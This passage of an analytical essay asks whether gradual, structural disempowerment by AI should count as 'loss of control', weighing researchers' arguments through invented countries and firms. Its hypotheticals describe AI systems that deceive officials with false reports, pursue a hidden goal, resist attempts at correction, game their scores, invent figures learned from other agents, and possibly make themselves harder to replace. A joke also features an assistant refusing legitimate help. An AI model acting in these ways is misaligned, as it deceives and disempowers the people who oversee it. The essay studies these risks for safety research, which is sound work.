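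Fabien Roger, another sceptic in the discussion, said the argument rests on three assumptions. The first is that AI is aligned well enough for its creators to easily prevent gross lying and tampering with measurements. The second is that no powerful society gives AI systems strong property rights before it is confident that they share human values. The third is that there is no world war so desperate that people would risk destroying humanity to win it. Roger thought these assumptions would probably hold but was not very sure, and expected a much wider range of disasters if they failed.

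Davidson asks how the process could disempower Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the leading AI companies. They would have truthful advisers if they wanted them, they are few enough to negotiate, and they deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. Davidson accepts that there is a coherent scenario in which all humans lose power even though developers have solved alignment, but guesses that it is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. This is a rough guess, based on a couple of days' work on the paper.

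The argument's conclusion is also weaker than it first appears, because it only concerns everybody losing power. The resident of a poor district has lost her influence over credit even if three hundred shareholders have kept theirs. Greenblatt worries about people using AI to seize power, and Davidson finds the gradual process much more convincing when it disempowers most people but spares those who own capital and control AI. Davidson's version still counts as structural disempowerment, because the owners only have to let competition continue and don't have to seize power.

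The shareholders chose to hold shares in banks that were cutting their costs, but none of them voted on whether elections should keep affecting who gets a loan. Step 4 therefore doesn't clearly cover them, though a sceptic could say it does because they chose what happened.

### Warnings that don't help

Kulveit's co-authors mostly dispute step 3. An aligned adviser at Alder would explain that both lenders would be better off if both kept human review, but would still advise Alder to delegate, because Alder can't control what Birch does. Birch's adviser would say the same. Both managers would understand what was happening to them. One co-author suggested that the outcome depends on how hard it is to coordinate. If it is easy, people may be fine, but if it is hard, they could knowingly end up worse off.

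Good advisers might reduce that cost. The promise between Alder and Birch was fragile partly because neither could tell whether the other's loan officers were really reading the files. AI might be able to check, but each lender would have to trust the system doing the checking. Davidson, trying to make the best case for the other side, describes this problem between countries. One country's AI can't verify another's without inspecting its training data and code, and the second country won't allow that because it fears the inspector will pass its secrets to a rival.

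An agreement can also fail because too few people take part. In the discussion under the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, the researcher Steven Byrnes pointed out that a treaty against racing fails if half of the decision-makers let their AI assistants negotiate it and the other half think the idea is stupid. Even small gaps in participation can be enough to make an agreement fail. If twenty banks each independently have a 95 percent chance of joining, all twenty join only about 36 percent of the time. Competition law may also forbid such an agreement. A statute, however, needs only a majority in parliament, so step 3 is much more plausible for banks within one country than for countries that compete with each other.

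Another co-author and Greenblatt discussed a simple model of this competition. People in team A tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Those in team B do the same but insist on staying in charge. The co-author predicted that team A would win and that its humans would no longer be in power. Greenblatt asked why only one team could survive, and why B's AI couldn't gain power the same way as A's while letting its humans decide how the resources are finally used. Greenblatt thinks ensuring this would set B back only once. The co-author expects it to keep setting B back, because checking that a system is still trustworthy takes a lot of time and resources, and less careful rivals won't do it.

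That disagreement matters more than almost anything else in the exchange. After twenty years, a team that fell 10 percent behind its rival once still has 90 percent of the rival's power, while one that fell a further 10 percent behind every year has about 12 percent. Neither side offered evidence on which case is closer to the truth, and the answer may change as methods for checking AI systems improve.

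### Advice that nobody takes, and wants that change

Byrnes, who was unsure which side was right, doubted steps 1 and 2. Hugo Chávez could have consulted any economist in the world about price controls in Venezuela, and every one would have warned against them. Byrnes saw no reason to expect that being able to consult any AI would have changed the result. Officials also usually ask what the standard procedure is or how to avoid embarrassment, rather than whether a policy is wise, and an obedient assistant answers the question they asked.

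Kulveit jokingly imagined an assistant that does give the warning, telling its user that society is on course for gradual disempowerment and that only a massive reform of government would prevent it. The assistant then declines to help with anything that might destabilise the government, because that would be illegal, and offers mental health advice instead. The joke illustrates how safeguards that stop AI from helping with a coup might also stop it from helping people resist a bad system, depending on what its developers prohibit.

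Greenblatt replied that powerful people would still ask whether a new arrangement would strip them of power, since shareholders, board members and ministers have a strong interest in knowing. Greenblatt found it hard to believe that none of them would consult an adviser before the organisations they run had deluded them. This seems right for many chief executives but less so for voters, who each gain very little from studying how a ministry uses its software.

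People might also stop wanting the influence they are losing. Kulveit objected to Davidson that culture largely sets consumers' preferences, which economists usually take as given, so whoever produces most of the culture will shape what people want. Having money only partly protects people from this. Kulveit gives the example of anonymous social media accounts whose owners earn very little but influence some of the richest people in the world.

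Davidson replied that humans would own the AI systems that produced the culture, and that people harmed by bad ideas would visibly do worse, while others would copy those who were flourishing. Another participant cited Voltaire, whom French aristocrats read despite his hostility to them because hardly anybody on their own side was as witty. AI could make wit easy to produce, so even if people who favour human control paid for only 1 percent of the AI systems writing for the public, their side might be just as entertaining as the other 99 percent. This argument has some force against the worry that their side would be dull, but less against the worry that people will enjoy an idea that slowly makes them care less about voting.

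These exchanges show that the sceptical argument relies on a high standard of alignment without stating it. An adviser that meets the second standard does what its user intends, so it may never volunteer an unwelcome warning to someone who asked for help with a budget. Step 1 is most plausible for an adviser that protects the user's interests, including those the user would rather not think about. If "aligned" means that, the argument is fairly strong for people who have such advisers. But then it doesn't show that disempowerment requires misalignment in Kulveit's sense, because Kulveit's standard of alignment is much easier to meet.

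Davidson considered whether developers might be able to build truthful AI advisers but not sell them. Customers may prefer AI that flatters them and their politics, and a company that sells such AI has reason to avoid an internal model that would tell staff the product is flattering its users. Davidson found this argument more convincing than expected but still didn't think the threat was large, because AI has to be truthful where people can check its answers, and that honesty may carry over to other subjects.

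Byrnes pointed out that even an adviser that serves its users' deeper interests is, in a way, manipulating them if it makes them wiser by steering them away from their present beliefs. Developers would have to decide which of a user's wishes count as wise, and users might not be able to tell if the developers got that wrong.

### Whether an institution can be the misaligned party

Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "misaligned" to institutions as well as AI systems, so in their scenario the AI systems can be aligned while the institutions that use them are not. They say economies, states and cultures are fairly well aligned with people today because they need people, but are likely to become misaligned when they no longer do. One co-author calls the misalignment of our civilisation a possible second alignment problem.

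This is why Kulveit expects alignment to help less than the sceptics think. An institution will align its AI with itself, and the person nominally in charge may have little say in what the institution does. Kulveit's example is HM Revenue and Customs, which still collects British taxes in the name of the King. Medieval kings had a lot of say over taxes and could spend the money, but the present King has no such power. If the tax authority installed a perfectly loyal AI system, the King would gain nothing from its loyalty. A republic could instead make its AI systems obey one person, such as the president, but that would turn it into a personal dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to fight the change.

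Another participant objected that kings didn't lose their power gently. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, James II lost his throne, and later monarchs gave way peacefully because they knew what had happened to the others. On that reading, the history looks more like a violent takeover followed by a few prudent surrenders. Davidson asked why officials would fail to notice that a system was bypassing them to serve the state, and why a system loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people.

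One of Kulveit's co-authors had sketched a possible answer in the earlier discussion. In this scenario, some officials want a government's AI to pursue world peace and others want it to put domestic interests first, so its directives conflict, and factions compete to edit them. The system faithfully follows whatever the current text says. Over time it comes to serve the growth of one part of the government, and everyone else is sidelined. The officials notice this, but they are fighting each other.

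Whether an institution can be misaligned in the same sense as an AI system depends on how much it behaves like an agent. A bank has objectives, collects information, acts on it and changes course when it misses a target, and it keeps doing so when its staff change. A market, by contrast, follows no instructions and reports to nobody. Calling an economy misaligned is harmless shorthand for saying that it produces results people don't want, as long as nobody concludes that the economy has plans. A state falls between a bank and a market, since its ministries often work against each other.

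Suppose Ines says that the bank is the misaligned agent. Tomas doesn't have to change his mind, because the narrow definition covers only AI systems and the bank is a company. But his position becomes harder to state as the bank automates. If the directors make one decision in a hundred and AI makes the rest, AI systems do almost everything the bank does.

Suppose the government drafts a bill that would force banks to lend in poor districts, and this bank tells its system to defeat it. The system writes to legislators, finds a flaw in the bill and wins a court case, all legally and as instructed. The international reports count a case as active loss of control if AI systems undermine human control because someone instructed them to. If the control in question is the public's control over credit, the bank's system might qualify. A case with no misaligned AI would then count as active loss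 of control, although the definition was surely meant for more dramatic cases. Tomas could reply that the bank never lost control of its system and that companies have always lobbied. The strength of that reply depends on how much an automated bank differs from an ordinary one.

### If cheating spread between agents

The argument so far assumes that someone could examine each system and tell whether it was aligned. That would be much harder if agents could pick up bad habits from one another. One such habit is *reward hacking*, getting credit for a task by exploiting how it is scored, as the loan system did when it split its loans.

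Suppose each ministry's system reports honestly when it works alone, but starts inventing figures after it sees another ministry's system do so and get credit for the work.

This would resemble structural disempowerment in one respect. A developer who tested each system separately would find little wrong, because the problem would appear only when the systems worked together. Each system could pass its own test and still start inventing figures within a few months.

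It would not be a purely structural case, though, because each system that invented figures would itself be acting against the intention of the officials who set the task, and so would fail the second standard. The systems at Alder and Birch never do that. Invented figures also needn't reduce anyone's influence if officials notice them and can replace the systems.

This possibility gives both sides of the debate about advisers an argument. Sceptics could point out that the harm would come from misaligned behaviour, as they predicted. But step 3 of their argument relies on large numbers of AI advisers negotiating with one another on people's behalf, and an adviser that is honest when it works alone might not stay honest when it deals with other advisers. If a regulator found invented figures at several banks, she would need to know whether the systems had learned to invent them from each other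 or the directors had asked for them. The systems would still be doing what their users intended only in the second case.

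## Arguments for counting it as loss of control

Suppose the regulator finds that every figure is genuine and every system does what its bank intends. Tomas, who tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, would conclude that the country has a serious problem but still controls its AI. Ines, the auditor, would answer that people can no longer steer their country, and that this was the reason to worry about losing control of AI.

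### The same loss by two routes

Ines's answer is an argument about what the category is for:

1. Losing control of AI matters because people can then no longer steer their society or correct its mistakes.
2. Structural disempowerment also leaves people unable to steer or correct.
3. A category of risk should cover every case of the harm that people created it to prevent.
4. So loss of control should include structural disempowerment.

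The first step fits much of the existing writing. Chin and colleagues observe that authors often imply that losing control of AI systems would lead to losing influence over the world, though it isn't always clear how. But not everyone has to accept this step. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* mentions a view on which loss of control is a harm in itself, alongside death and financial loss. On that view, people who live comfortably but have no control have already been harmed. Someone who fears loss of control only because it might kill people will see little resemblance between a rogue AI system and a prosperous country whose people have gradually lost influence to AI.

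The second step holds only when the loss of influence has gone far enough. Kulveit and colleagues describe their scenario as a gradual loss of control of our own civilisation, and argue that it could be effectively irreversible even if AI systems never coordinate to seize power. However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people who delegate to AI may keep real decision rights, alternatives to the AI systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The argument therefore fits the country with the banks much better in year twenty than in year three.

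We can test the argument by comparing two invented countries, Corra and Dellen. After thirty years, AI systems in both decide on lending, taxes and public spending, and most people live well. Each country has just elected a government that promised more lending in poor districts, and neither can deliver it. Corra reached this point through deception: for ten years its AI systems sent officials false reports that made human staff look slow and careless, and the officials dismissed the staff. Dellen reached it through competition, like the country in the earlier example of the banks and ministries.

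Suppose engineers discovered in year twenty-five that Corra's systems had a hidden goal, and replaced every faulty system with an honest one. Without this change, the two countries would differ in an important way, because Corra's systems would resist any attempt to rebuild the staff. By year twenty-five, nobody in Corra could do the work without AI. In year thirty, Corra and Dellen therefore have the same software and the same shortage of trained people.

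Most people would probably say that Corra lost control and hasn't regained it. No AI system there deceives anyone now, but its people still lack control because they can't change how their country works. The people of Dellen can't change theirs either. Since the two countries don't differ in year thirty, anyone who says that only Corra has lost control has to appeal to their histories.

Tomas can reasonably appeal to a harm's history, because people often classify harms by cause. A murder and a fall from a ladder may leave identical injuries, but the police look for a culprit only in the murder, and locking up murderers doesn't prevent falls. Researchers commonly sort AI risks by cause too. Chin and colleagues mention a division into misuse, misalignment and structural risks, which places loss of control close to misalignment.

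The remedies differ too. Better tests for deception might have saved Corra in year five, but they would have found nothing in Dellen. Kulveit and colleagues themselves think their scenario would merit substantially different research and policies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends several independent layers of safeguards against accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, but acknowledges that these layers may do less to manage systemic risks.

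Ines could reply that people also need words for results, whatever caused them. A coroner uses "death" as well as "murder", though only "murder" specifies a kind of cause. "Loss of control" seems more like "death". Stix and colleagues reviewed how other industries use the phrase and found that in aviation it can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, and for cars, that a turning movement has taken the car off the driver's intended path. Ice or a driver's mistake could cause a car to do that as easily as a mechanical fault could. But they also found that in cybersecurity the phrase can mean unauthorised access to personal data, so other industries don't offer a settled meaning for AI researchers to borrow.

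A better reply is that the existing category already includes more than one cause, since it covers AI systems that undermine human control because someone told them to. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* suggests that someone might give such an instruction because they believe people should not resist being succeeded by AI, a view that one founding figure of modern machine learning has defended. The system would then be doing exactly what its user asked. If a deliberate handover counts as loss of control, the absence of misalignment can't be enough to exclude Dellen.

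Tomas can still consistently answer that the system in the deliberate handover ends up resisting people, while none of the systems in Dellen does. But his category then depends on how AI systems behave towards people rather than on what caused that behaviour, so the comparison with murder and accident no longer supports it very well.

Other writers draw the line differently. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which is about responding to emergencies, limits the term to cases that threaten catastrophe or worse, and includes the complete marginalisation of humanity among the possible outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists causes separately from outcomes, so it does not have to choose where to draw the line. It gives four ways a disaster could start (misalignment, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment) and three outcomes, one of which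 is permanent disempowerment. In such a scheme, Corra and Dellen would be listed under different causes but the same outcome.

The argument from the same loss therefore shows that someone can reasonably define loss of control by its result. It doesn't show that Tomas is mistaken, provided he has another name for what happened to Dellen and takes it just as seriously.

### When dependence meets a fault

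Corra and Dellen are easy to label because each has a single cause. Ines can also argue that real cases would seldom have just one. A misaligned system can do lasting harm only if it has access to something important and permission to act on it. Institutions that depend on AI give it both, often because their rivals have. So a real disaster would often need dependence as well as misalignment, and an assessor who studied only one would misjudge the risk.

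The 2026 international report partly accepts this. Although its chapter on loss of control excludes passive cases, it lists three features of a system's surroundings that affect the risk: how critical the processes it works with are, what resources it can reach, and what it may do without asking.

Stix and colleagues develop the idea further with their *state of vulnerability*, in which AI needs only a trigger to cause loss of control. They compare this state to a powder keg, which is harmless until a spark reaches it. They say people can create the vulnerability by misjudging the system, by accepting more risk in return for more usefulness, or by giving in to competition. In their account, the system can also create it, for example by exploiting a security flaw to gain access nobody meant to give it.

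Stix and colleagues say the malfunction that triggers loss of control need not be misalignment. It can also be a "pure malfunction", in which a system stops working as intended. Their example is a very rare string of letters that confused some older GPT models. When users asked what the string referred to, a model explained the word "distribute" instead. They argue that even if researchers solved alignment, nobody could prove in advance that a system would never fail in a similar way.

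Small annual risks also add up. If twenty institutions each have an independent 1 percent chance of a serious malfunction every year, the chance of at least one within twenty years is about 98 percent (1 − 0.99^400). Most malfunctions might do no lasting damage, but that depends on whether people can still step in.

A hypothetical medicine wholesaler, Rowan, shows how the two causes can combine. In year two, it uses an AI system to forecast what hospitals will need. In year four, a rival starts letting its system place orders directly, and Rowan does the same to keep up. By year seven, the system also decides which hospitals receive scarce drugs, because human buyers take too long. The last experienced buyer leaves in year nine. In year ten, a faulty software update causes the system to improve its delivery score by recording orders it can't fill as cancelled by the hospital, and 200 deliveries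 a month go missing.

An experienced buyer would have noticed the fault within a month and taken over the ordering, so Rowan would have lost only 200 deliveries. Without one, Rowan takes ten months to notice and another fourteen to replace the system, because nobody there can order medicines by hand, and it loses 4,800 deliveries. It would have lost none through dependence without the fault, so the other 4,600 required both. An investigator who had to attribute those 4,600 to either "misalignment" or "dependence" would have no good way to choose, and someone estimating the two risks separately could count the case twice or miss it.

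Misalignment could be even harder to identify if, in year eight, the system had advised Rowan not to hire new buyers and had been right about the costs. An investigator might never find out whether the system was only trying to save money or was already making itself harder to replace. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, also says in its profile of gradual disempowerment that the possible scenarios are difficult to disentangle from the risk of power-seeking AI.

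One objection is that something can contribute to loss of control without being an instance of it, just as a dry forest makes a fire more likely but isn't itself a fire. Stix and colleagues take this position about dependence. They consider loss of control implausible without a malfunction, however vulnerable a society has become. On their account, Rowan was vulnerable to loss of control in year nine but had not yet lost control.

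Ines could answer with a different comparison. A car's brakes fail on a long flat road, and the driver doesn't notice for an hour because he has no need to brake. The car speeds out of control only when he starts down a hill, but he lost the ability to stop it an hour earlier. Likewise, Rowan lost the ability to correct its ordering system in year nine, and the fault in year ten only exposed this.

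This answer will persuade only people who already think that control is the ability to correct things. People who think that control is lost only when a system does something unwanted will date the loss to year ten. So the argument from mixed cases can't justify the inclusive definition unless it is combined with the argument from the same loss. It also barely applies to Dellen, where nothing ever goes wrong with the systems.

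This argument alone supports the more modest conclusion that anyone who assesses loss of control has to examine how much institutions depend on AI. Stix and colleagues would agree, since their first recommendation is to avoid the state of vulnerability. Their account also shows that a narrow definition of loss of control need not require misalignment, because a pure malfunction can also trigger loss of control.

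### Who looks after the risk

The third argument concerns what happens to a risk that falls outside the category:

1. Governments, funders and researchers use "loss of control" to decide what to study and prevent.
2. They tend to overlook risks that the terms they use leave out.
3. Structural disempowerment may be very serious, and no other established category makes anyone responsible for it.
4. So they should count it as loss of control.

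The best-known evidence is a remark in the 2025 international report that passive scenarios had received "particularly limited study". A newer example is *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, which reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could make an AI system hard to control, such as deception and self-preservation. It lists the absence of passive and delegated routes to loss of control among its limitations.

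They also advise regulators with few resources to give loss of control attention in proportion to the evidence, but warn that risks with complicated causes may look less well supported than equally dangerous risks with simple causes. The warning applies even more to delegation. If reviewers leave it out because few people have studied it, and regulators then give it little attention because no review covers it, delegation can stay neglected even though no one has judged the risk to be small.

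However, the 2025 remark fits the argument less well than it first appears to. That report counted passive scenarios as loss of control, but researchers had still neglected them, so the label had not been enough to prevent the neglect.

In the essay *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit suggests other reasons for the neglect. People who hear that AI could weaken their hold on the economy often reply that the state will step in. If the state looks vulnerable, they turn to culture and democracy, and if culture looks vulnerable, they turn back to the economy or the government, so they never consider all three together. Kulveit has found this pattern especially common among people who specialise in one of these areas.

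Drawing on personal conversations rather than a survey, Kulveit guesses that fewer than ten economists take the scenario seriously, and thinks the leading AI companies have little incentive to study a danger that their technical work may not reduce. One reader who works on technical alignment admitted to a similar impulse to dismiss the problem. That reader had plenty of ideas about alignment but none about this problem, and calling it loss of control wouldn't change that.

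Tomas could therefore propose a separate category with its own experts and budget. This is already happening on a small scale. 80,000 Hours gives gradual disempowerment its own profile, separate from power-seeking AI, and names four organisations where people might work on it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, has a category called "loss of human agency and autonomy", whose description begins with people delegating key decisions to AI.

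The study also covered who should be responsible for the risk. One expert raised the rating for developers of general-purpose AI from "highly" to "primarily" responsible, arguing that their designs determine how much autonomy people keep. So a separate category can make someone responsible, but it may be the wrong party for this problem. A developer can make its model easy to override, but it can't stop Alder and Birch from competing for borrowers. The category's description also focuses on harms to individuals, such as feeling disempowered or losing mental abilities. A bank director who fully understands the situation but can't change it might never suffer those harms.

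Ines's best reply is that separate categories leave gaps between them. Suppose a bank plans to borrow staff from a ministry if its AI system fails, the ministry plans to borrow from the tax authority, and the tax authority plans to borrow from the bank. Each plan is sensible on its own, and only someone who reads all three will notice that nobody has any staff to lend. But an official responsible for structural disempowerment could read all three plans just as well as one responsible for loss of control. Someone has to have this job, but the argument doesn't establish that it must be called loss of control.

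The argument from neglect also gives a practical reason to use "loss of control" in this broader sense, which is different from evidence that the term already has that meaning. If officials agreed to fund work on structural disempowerment under its own name, the argument from neglect would be much weaker, but the argument that the loss is the same would be unaffected.

### Recognising slow catastrophes without the label

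*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) offers a way to take slow routes to disaster seriously without first deciding what to call them. Existential risks could end in human extinction or in a decline from which humanity never recovers. Writers usually picture a *decisive* risk, in which a superintelligent system abruptly causes a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh adds an *accumulative* risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the combined effect may be irreversible.

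Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack, which a healthier society might have survived, shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Countries busy with their own crises can't organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

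This differs from structural disempowerment. The story depends heavily on criminals and propagandists, and it ends in a collapse. The country with the banks has no malicious actors and may never collapse, so it resembles only the first half of the story, the slow loss of resilience. The distinction is also about how a catastrophe develops rather than whether anyone controls AI, so an accumulative disaster could involve misaligned systems, obedient ones or both.

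The two kinds of risk call for different institutions. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh proposes central control of the most advanced AI, similar to nuclear non-proliferation rules. For accumulative risks, she proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for dangers to the whole system. Such a network might notice that the three institutions are counting on one another's staff.

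Kasirzadeh argues that the complex interactions among many small disruptions are a reason to monitor them, even if nobody can predict those interactions. But Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, and without them a regulator wouldn't know when to intervene.

Kasirzadeh also warns of a "risk fragmentation problem", in which experts on social harms, catastrophes and extinction use separate terms and methods, so dangers can build up unnoticed between their fields. This supports Ines's worry about gaps, but Kasirzadeh proposes connecting the fields, which Tomas could accept without changing his definition.

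### How far the arguments reach

Ines's case depends mostly on the argument from the same loss. If that argument fails, the argument from mixed cases supports only the claim that we should check how much institutions depend on AI, and the argument from neglect supports only the claim that somebody should take charge of the problem. If it succeeds, the other two arguments add practical reasons to adopt the inclusive definition, because assessors who ignore dependence will misjudge even the misaligned systems that worry Tomas most.

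Tomas can keep the narrow definition if his assessments treat dependence as a cause of loss of control and some other body has the job of preventing what happened in Dellen. The second condition is harder to meet because the existing separate categories are small or focus on individuals.

The arguments also don't establish how likely Dellen's history is, whether its people would mind, or where an inclusive category would end. If loss of control means being unable to steer, then a country that could no longer steer because its civil service was unresponsive, long before anyone used AI, would seem to have suffered the same loss.

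## The objection that ordinary institutional drift would count too

A third hypothetical country, Eskar, has no AI and hardly any computers in 1965. Like the governments of Corra and Dellen, its new government has promised more lending in poor districts and failed to deliver it, in this case because officials at the finance ministry delay its orders and wait for the next minister. Voters in Eskar have as little say over credit as voters in Dellen. If Dellen has lost control, Eskar seems to have lost it as well.

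Tomas can turn this into an objection. What happened in Eskar is *institutional drift*, the gradual movement of an institution away from its purposes or from the people it should serve. Drift is common, and markets, bureaucracies and machines were reducing most people's influence over decisions long before AI. If a fall in people's influence is enough for loss of control, all of those cases count. A category that covers Eskar's finance ministry no longer identifies a risk particular to AI, so it is too broad to be of much use to an AI safety institute.

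### AI compared with markets and bureaucracies

Several scholars would accept Tomas's history. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that large models have more in common with print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy than with intelligent agents. All of these compress what many people know into something others can use. When frost ruins a coffee harvest, the price goes up, and a café owner can react without knowing about the frost. The compression also leaves things out, such as the harm from carbon emissions, which market prices don't reflect unless a government taxes the emissions.

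Two of the same scholars, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, go further in *AI as Social Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think the "Singularity", the sudden transformation of human life that some technologists expect from AI, began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution. Markets and bureaucracies, which have no intentions, replaced older and more intimate ways of living with vast systems that are often indifferent to particular people. Chin and colleagues agree that people were losing control to varying degrees long before advanced AI.

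The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also stress continuity with the past. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the same institute published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations change slowly even when technology improves quickly. They also expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and more of people's work to involve controlling AI. If that had happened in banking, Dellen's loan officers would have become supervisors of AI instead of retiring without successors.

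None of this implies that ordinary drift is harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is normal technology, systemic risks such as concentrated power and democratic backsliding matter more than the catastrophes people usually discuss. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, and that societies need resilience against diffuse harms as well as disasters. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call existing institutions a source of stability but say that adapting to advanced AI will require dramatic institutional change. So Tomas can use their history, but not to dismiss what happened in Dellen. Farrell notes in *Understanding AI as a social technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor have few specific arguments about AI's political consequences.

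Critics dispute that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it adequately without aligning it. A 2026 essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that gradual effects don't establish continuity with earlier technologies. This is directly relevant to Tomas's objection, because Dellen changed gradually too. A process can be as slow as the spread of electricity and still lead to an outcome that electricity never did. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework except in the case of a discontinuity, for instance through AI that improves itself.

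### A quick reply, and what it costs

Ines could correctly answer that the inclusive definition already leaves out Eskar, because it covers only losses that come from relying on AI. But she wanted to classify Dellen with Corra because the result was the same, whatever the cause. To exclude Eskar because of its cause, she has to explain why it matters whether AI was involved but not whether the AI disobeyed.

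Ines's best explanation is that people often group results under a broad cause. A road safety agency counts deaths on the road whether the driver was drunk or the brakes failed, and it leaves out deaths at home without denying that they are deaths. Ines can likewise say that Eskar lost control too, though not because of AI. This makes her position consistent, but Tomas can still worry that "because of AI" would cover every computer system that ever escaped its supervisors or treated people badly.

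### Three real cases

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss in about half an hour. Trading programs had reacted to one another faster than people could follow, and for a short time nobody controlled the prices. The fall stopped soon after an automatic five-second pause in one futures market. Regulators then introduced trading pauses for individual shares. By evening, people had regained whatever power they had lost, so the crash caused no lasting loss of power and isn't structural disempowerment.

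Independent central banks are a better test, because they move important decisions beyond voters' reach indefinitely. In 1997 the British government let the Bank of England set interest rates, and voters have had no direct say over them since. But Parliament wrote the law and can repeal it, and the Treasury kept a power to direct the Bank in extreme economic circumstances. Like the overrides of Dellen's banks, that power might be expensive to use, since lenders who feared inflation could charge the government more. However, a government that used it would still find people who know how to set interest rates.

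An institution can also keep to its mandate and still miss something important. Farrell and colleagues say that central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the instabilities behind the 2008 crisis were building. If missing something important counted as loss of control, central banks would have lost control before 2008, with no AI involved.

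The third case is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that claimed back welfare payments using automated calculations that spread people's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a student earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half a year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging would make it look as if she had earned 500 dollars a fortnight while claiming, and the scheme would demand money she didn't owe. Unless she could find old payslips, she would have trouble proving otherwise. The scheme pursued hundreds of thousands of people before the government conceded in court in 2019 that such debts were unlawful. A royal commission condemned it in 2023.

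The people who received Robodebt's demands certainly lost control over part of their lives, but the government didn't lose control of the scheme. Ministers could easily have stopped it at any time, and eventually they did. The software also did only simple arithmetic, which nobody would now call AI. Counting Robodebt as loss of control would obscure the main complaint against it, which is that the people in charge kept using a tool they could have switched off.

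### What might set AI apart

So the three real cases don't fit the inclusive definition well. Ines still has to say what separates them from Dellen, and she has several possible answers.

One test is whether institutions still need people. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies have seized property, revoked rights and driven people to murder without any AI. But those societies still depended on human work, which left people with some influence, and they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. AI could remove that dependence. This test excludes Eskar, whose ministry consists of people who retire, talk to journalists and have relatives in poor districts. It also excludes the stock exchange, the central bank and the welfare agency.

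The test may also exclude Dellen, which is a problem for Ines. Dellen's banks no longer need loan officers, but they need borrowers, and the state may still depend on taxes from people's wages. Dellen would pass the test only if people's work stopped mattering to most of its institutions. The test identifies what could be new about AI, but only once the loss of influence is far advanced.

Farrell and colleagues could add that AI itself depends on the people who wrote its training text, the tens of thousands who rate its answers, and its users. But writers can't withhold text that a developer has already used, so this dependence gives them little bargaining power. Current work gives people more, but in software AI has taken over much of that work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote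 over 90 percent of the company's code in September 2026.

Another possible line is whether people can still correct what has gone wrong, as they did with the flash crash and Robodebt. Correction should mean regaining influence over the new arrangement rather than restoring the old one. Nobody could have restored the village economy after the Industrial Revolution, so requiring restoration would count industrialisation as loss of control. People in the industrial age could often regain influence. Farrell and colleagues list libel law and peer review for print, and deposit insurance and a securities regulator for markets. These worked unevenly, needed constant revision, and came about only because people campaigned for them over long periods.

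Dellen has at least temporarily lost control by this test, because its government can't get the lending it promised. Eskar is harder to classify, because a determined minister might replace the obstructive officials within five years or might face a civil service that outlasts every reformer. In the second case, Eskar has also lost control by this test, and Ines needs another reason to exclude it.

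The share of society affected also matters, mainly because healthy institutions can repair a broken one, as when courts helped to end Robodebt. Suppose four independent institutions (the courts, the press, parliament and the auditors) each have a 40 percent chance of forcing a correction in any year. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 87 percent (1 − 0.6⁴). If dependence on AI reduces each institution's chance to 5 percent, the combined chance falls to about 19 percent. A scandal that used to last about a year would then last about five, on average. But the share affected can't be the only test, since markets affect nearly everyone.

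Finally, Ines can require that the loss would not have happened without AI. This excludes Eskar and the central bank immediately, but it is harder to apply where drift was already under way. The forum post *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions how far institutions were serving people in the first place, and argues that the framework of Kulveit and colleagues depends on the answer. Suppose an election in Dellen could once shift lending to poor districts by 10 percentage points. By the time the banks adopted AI, this had fallen to 6 points, and now it is 1. AI accounts for 5 of the 9 points lost, but someone who compared only the start and the end would blame it for all 9.

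The table applies the four tests to each case.

| Case | Do institutions no longer need people? | Is correction out of reach? | Does it affect most of society? | Did it take AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | No | No | No, mainly one market | It took automation |
| Independent central bank | No | No | Yes | No |
| Robodebt | No | No | No, one programme | It took automation only for speed |
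| Industrial Revolution | No | Return yes, influence no | Yes | No |
| Eskar, 1965 | No | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Dellen, year thirty | Only in part | For years, at least | Yes | Yes |

Each test on its own has some difficulty drawing the line where Ines wants it. But she can combine three of them and count only losses that AI made possible, that extend across society, and that people can't reverse without unbearable sacrifice. That definition includes Dellen and excludes everything else in the table. Tomas's objection therefore rules out counting *any* fall in influence as loss of control, but it doesn't rule out a stricter inclusive definition.

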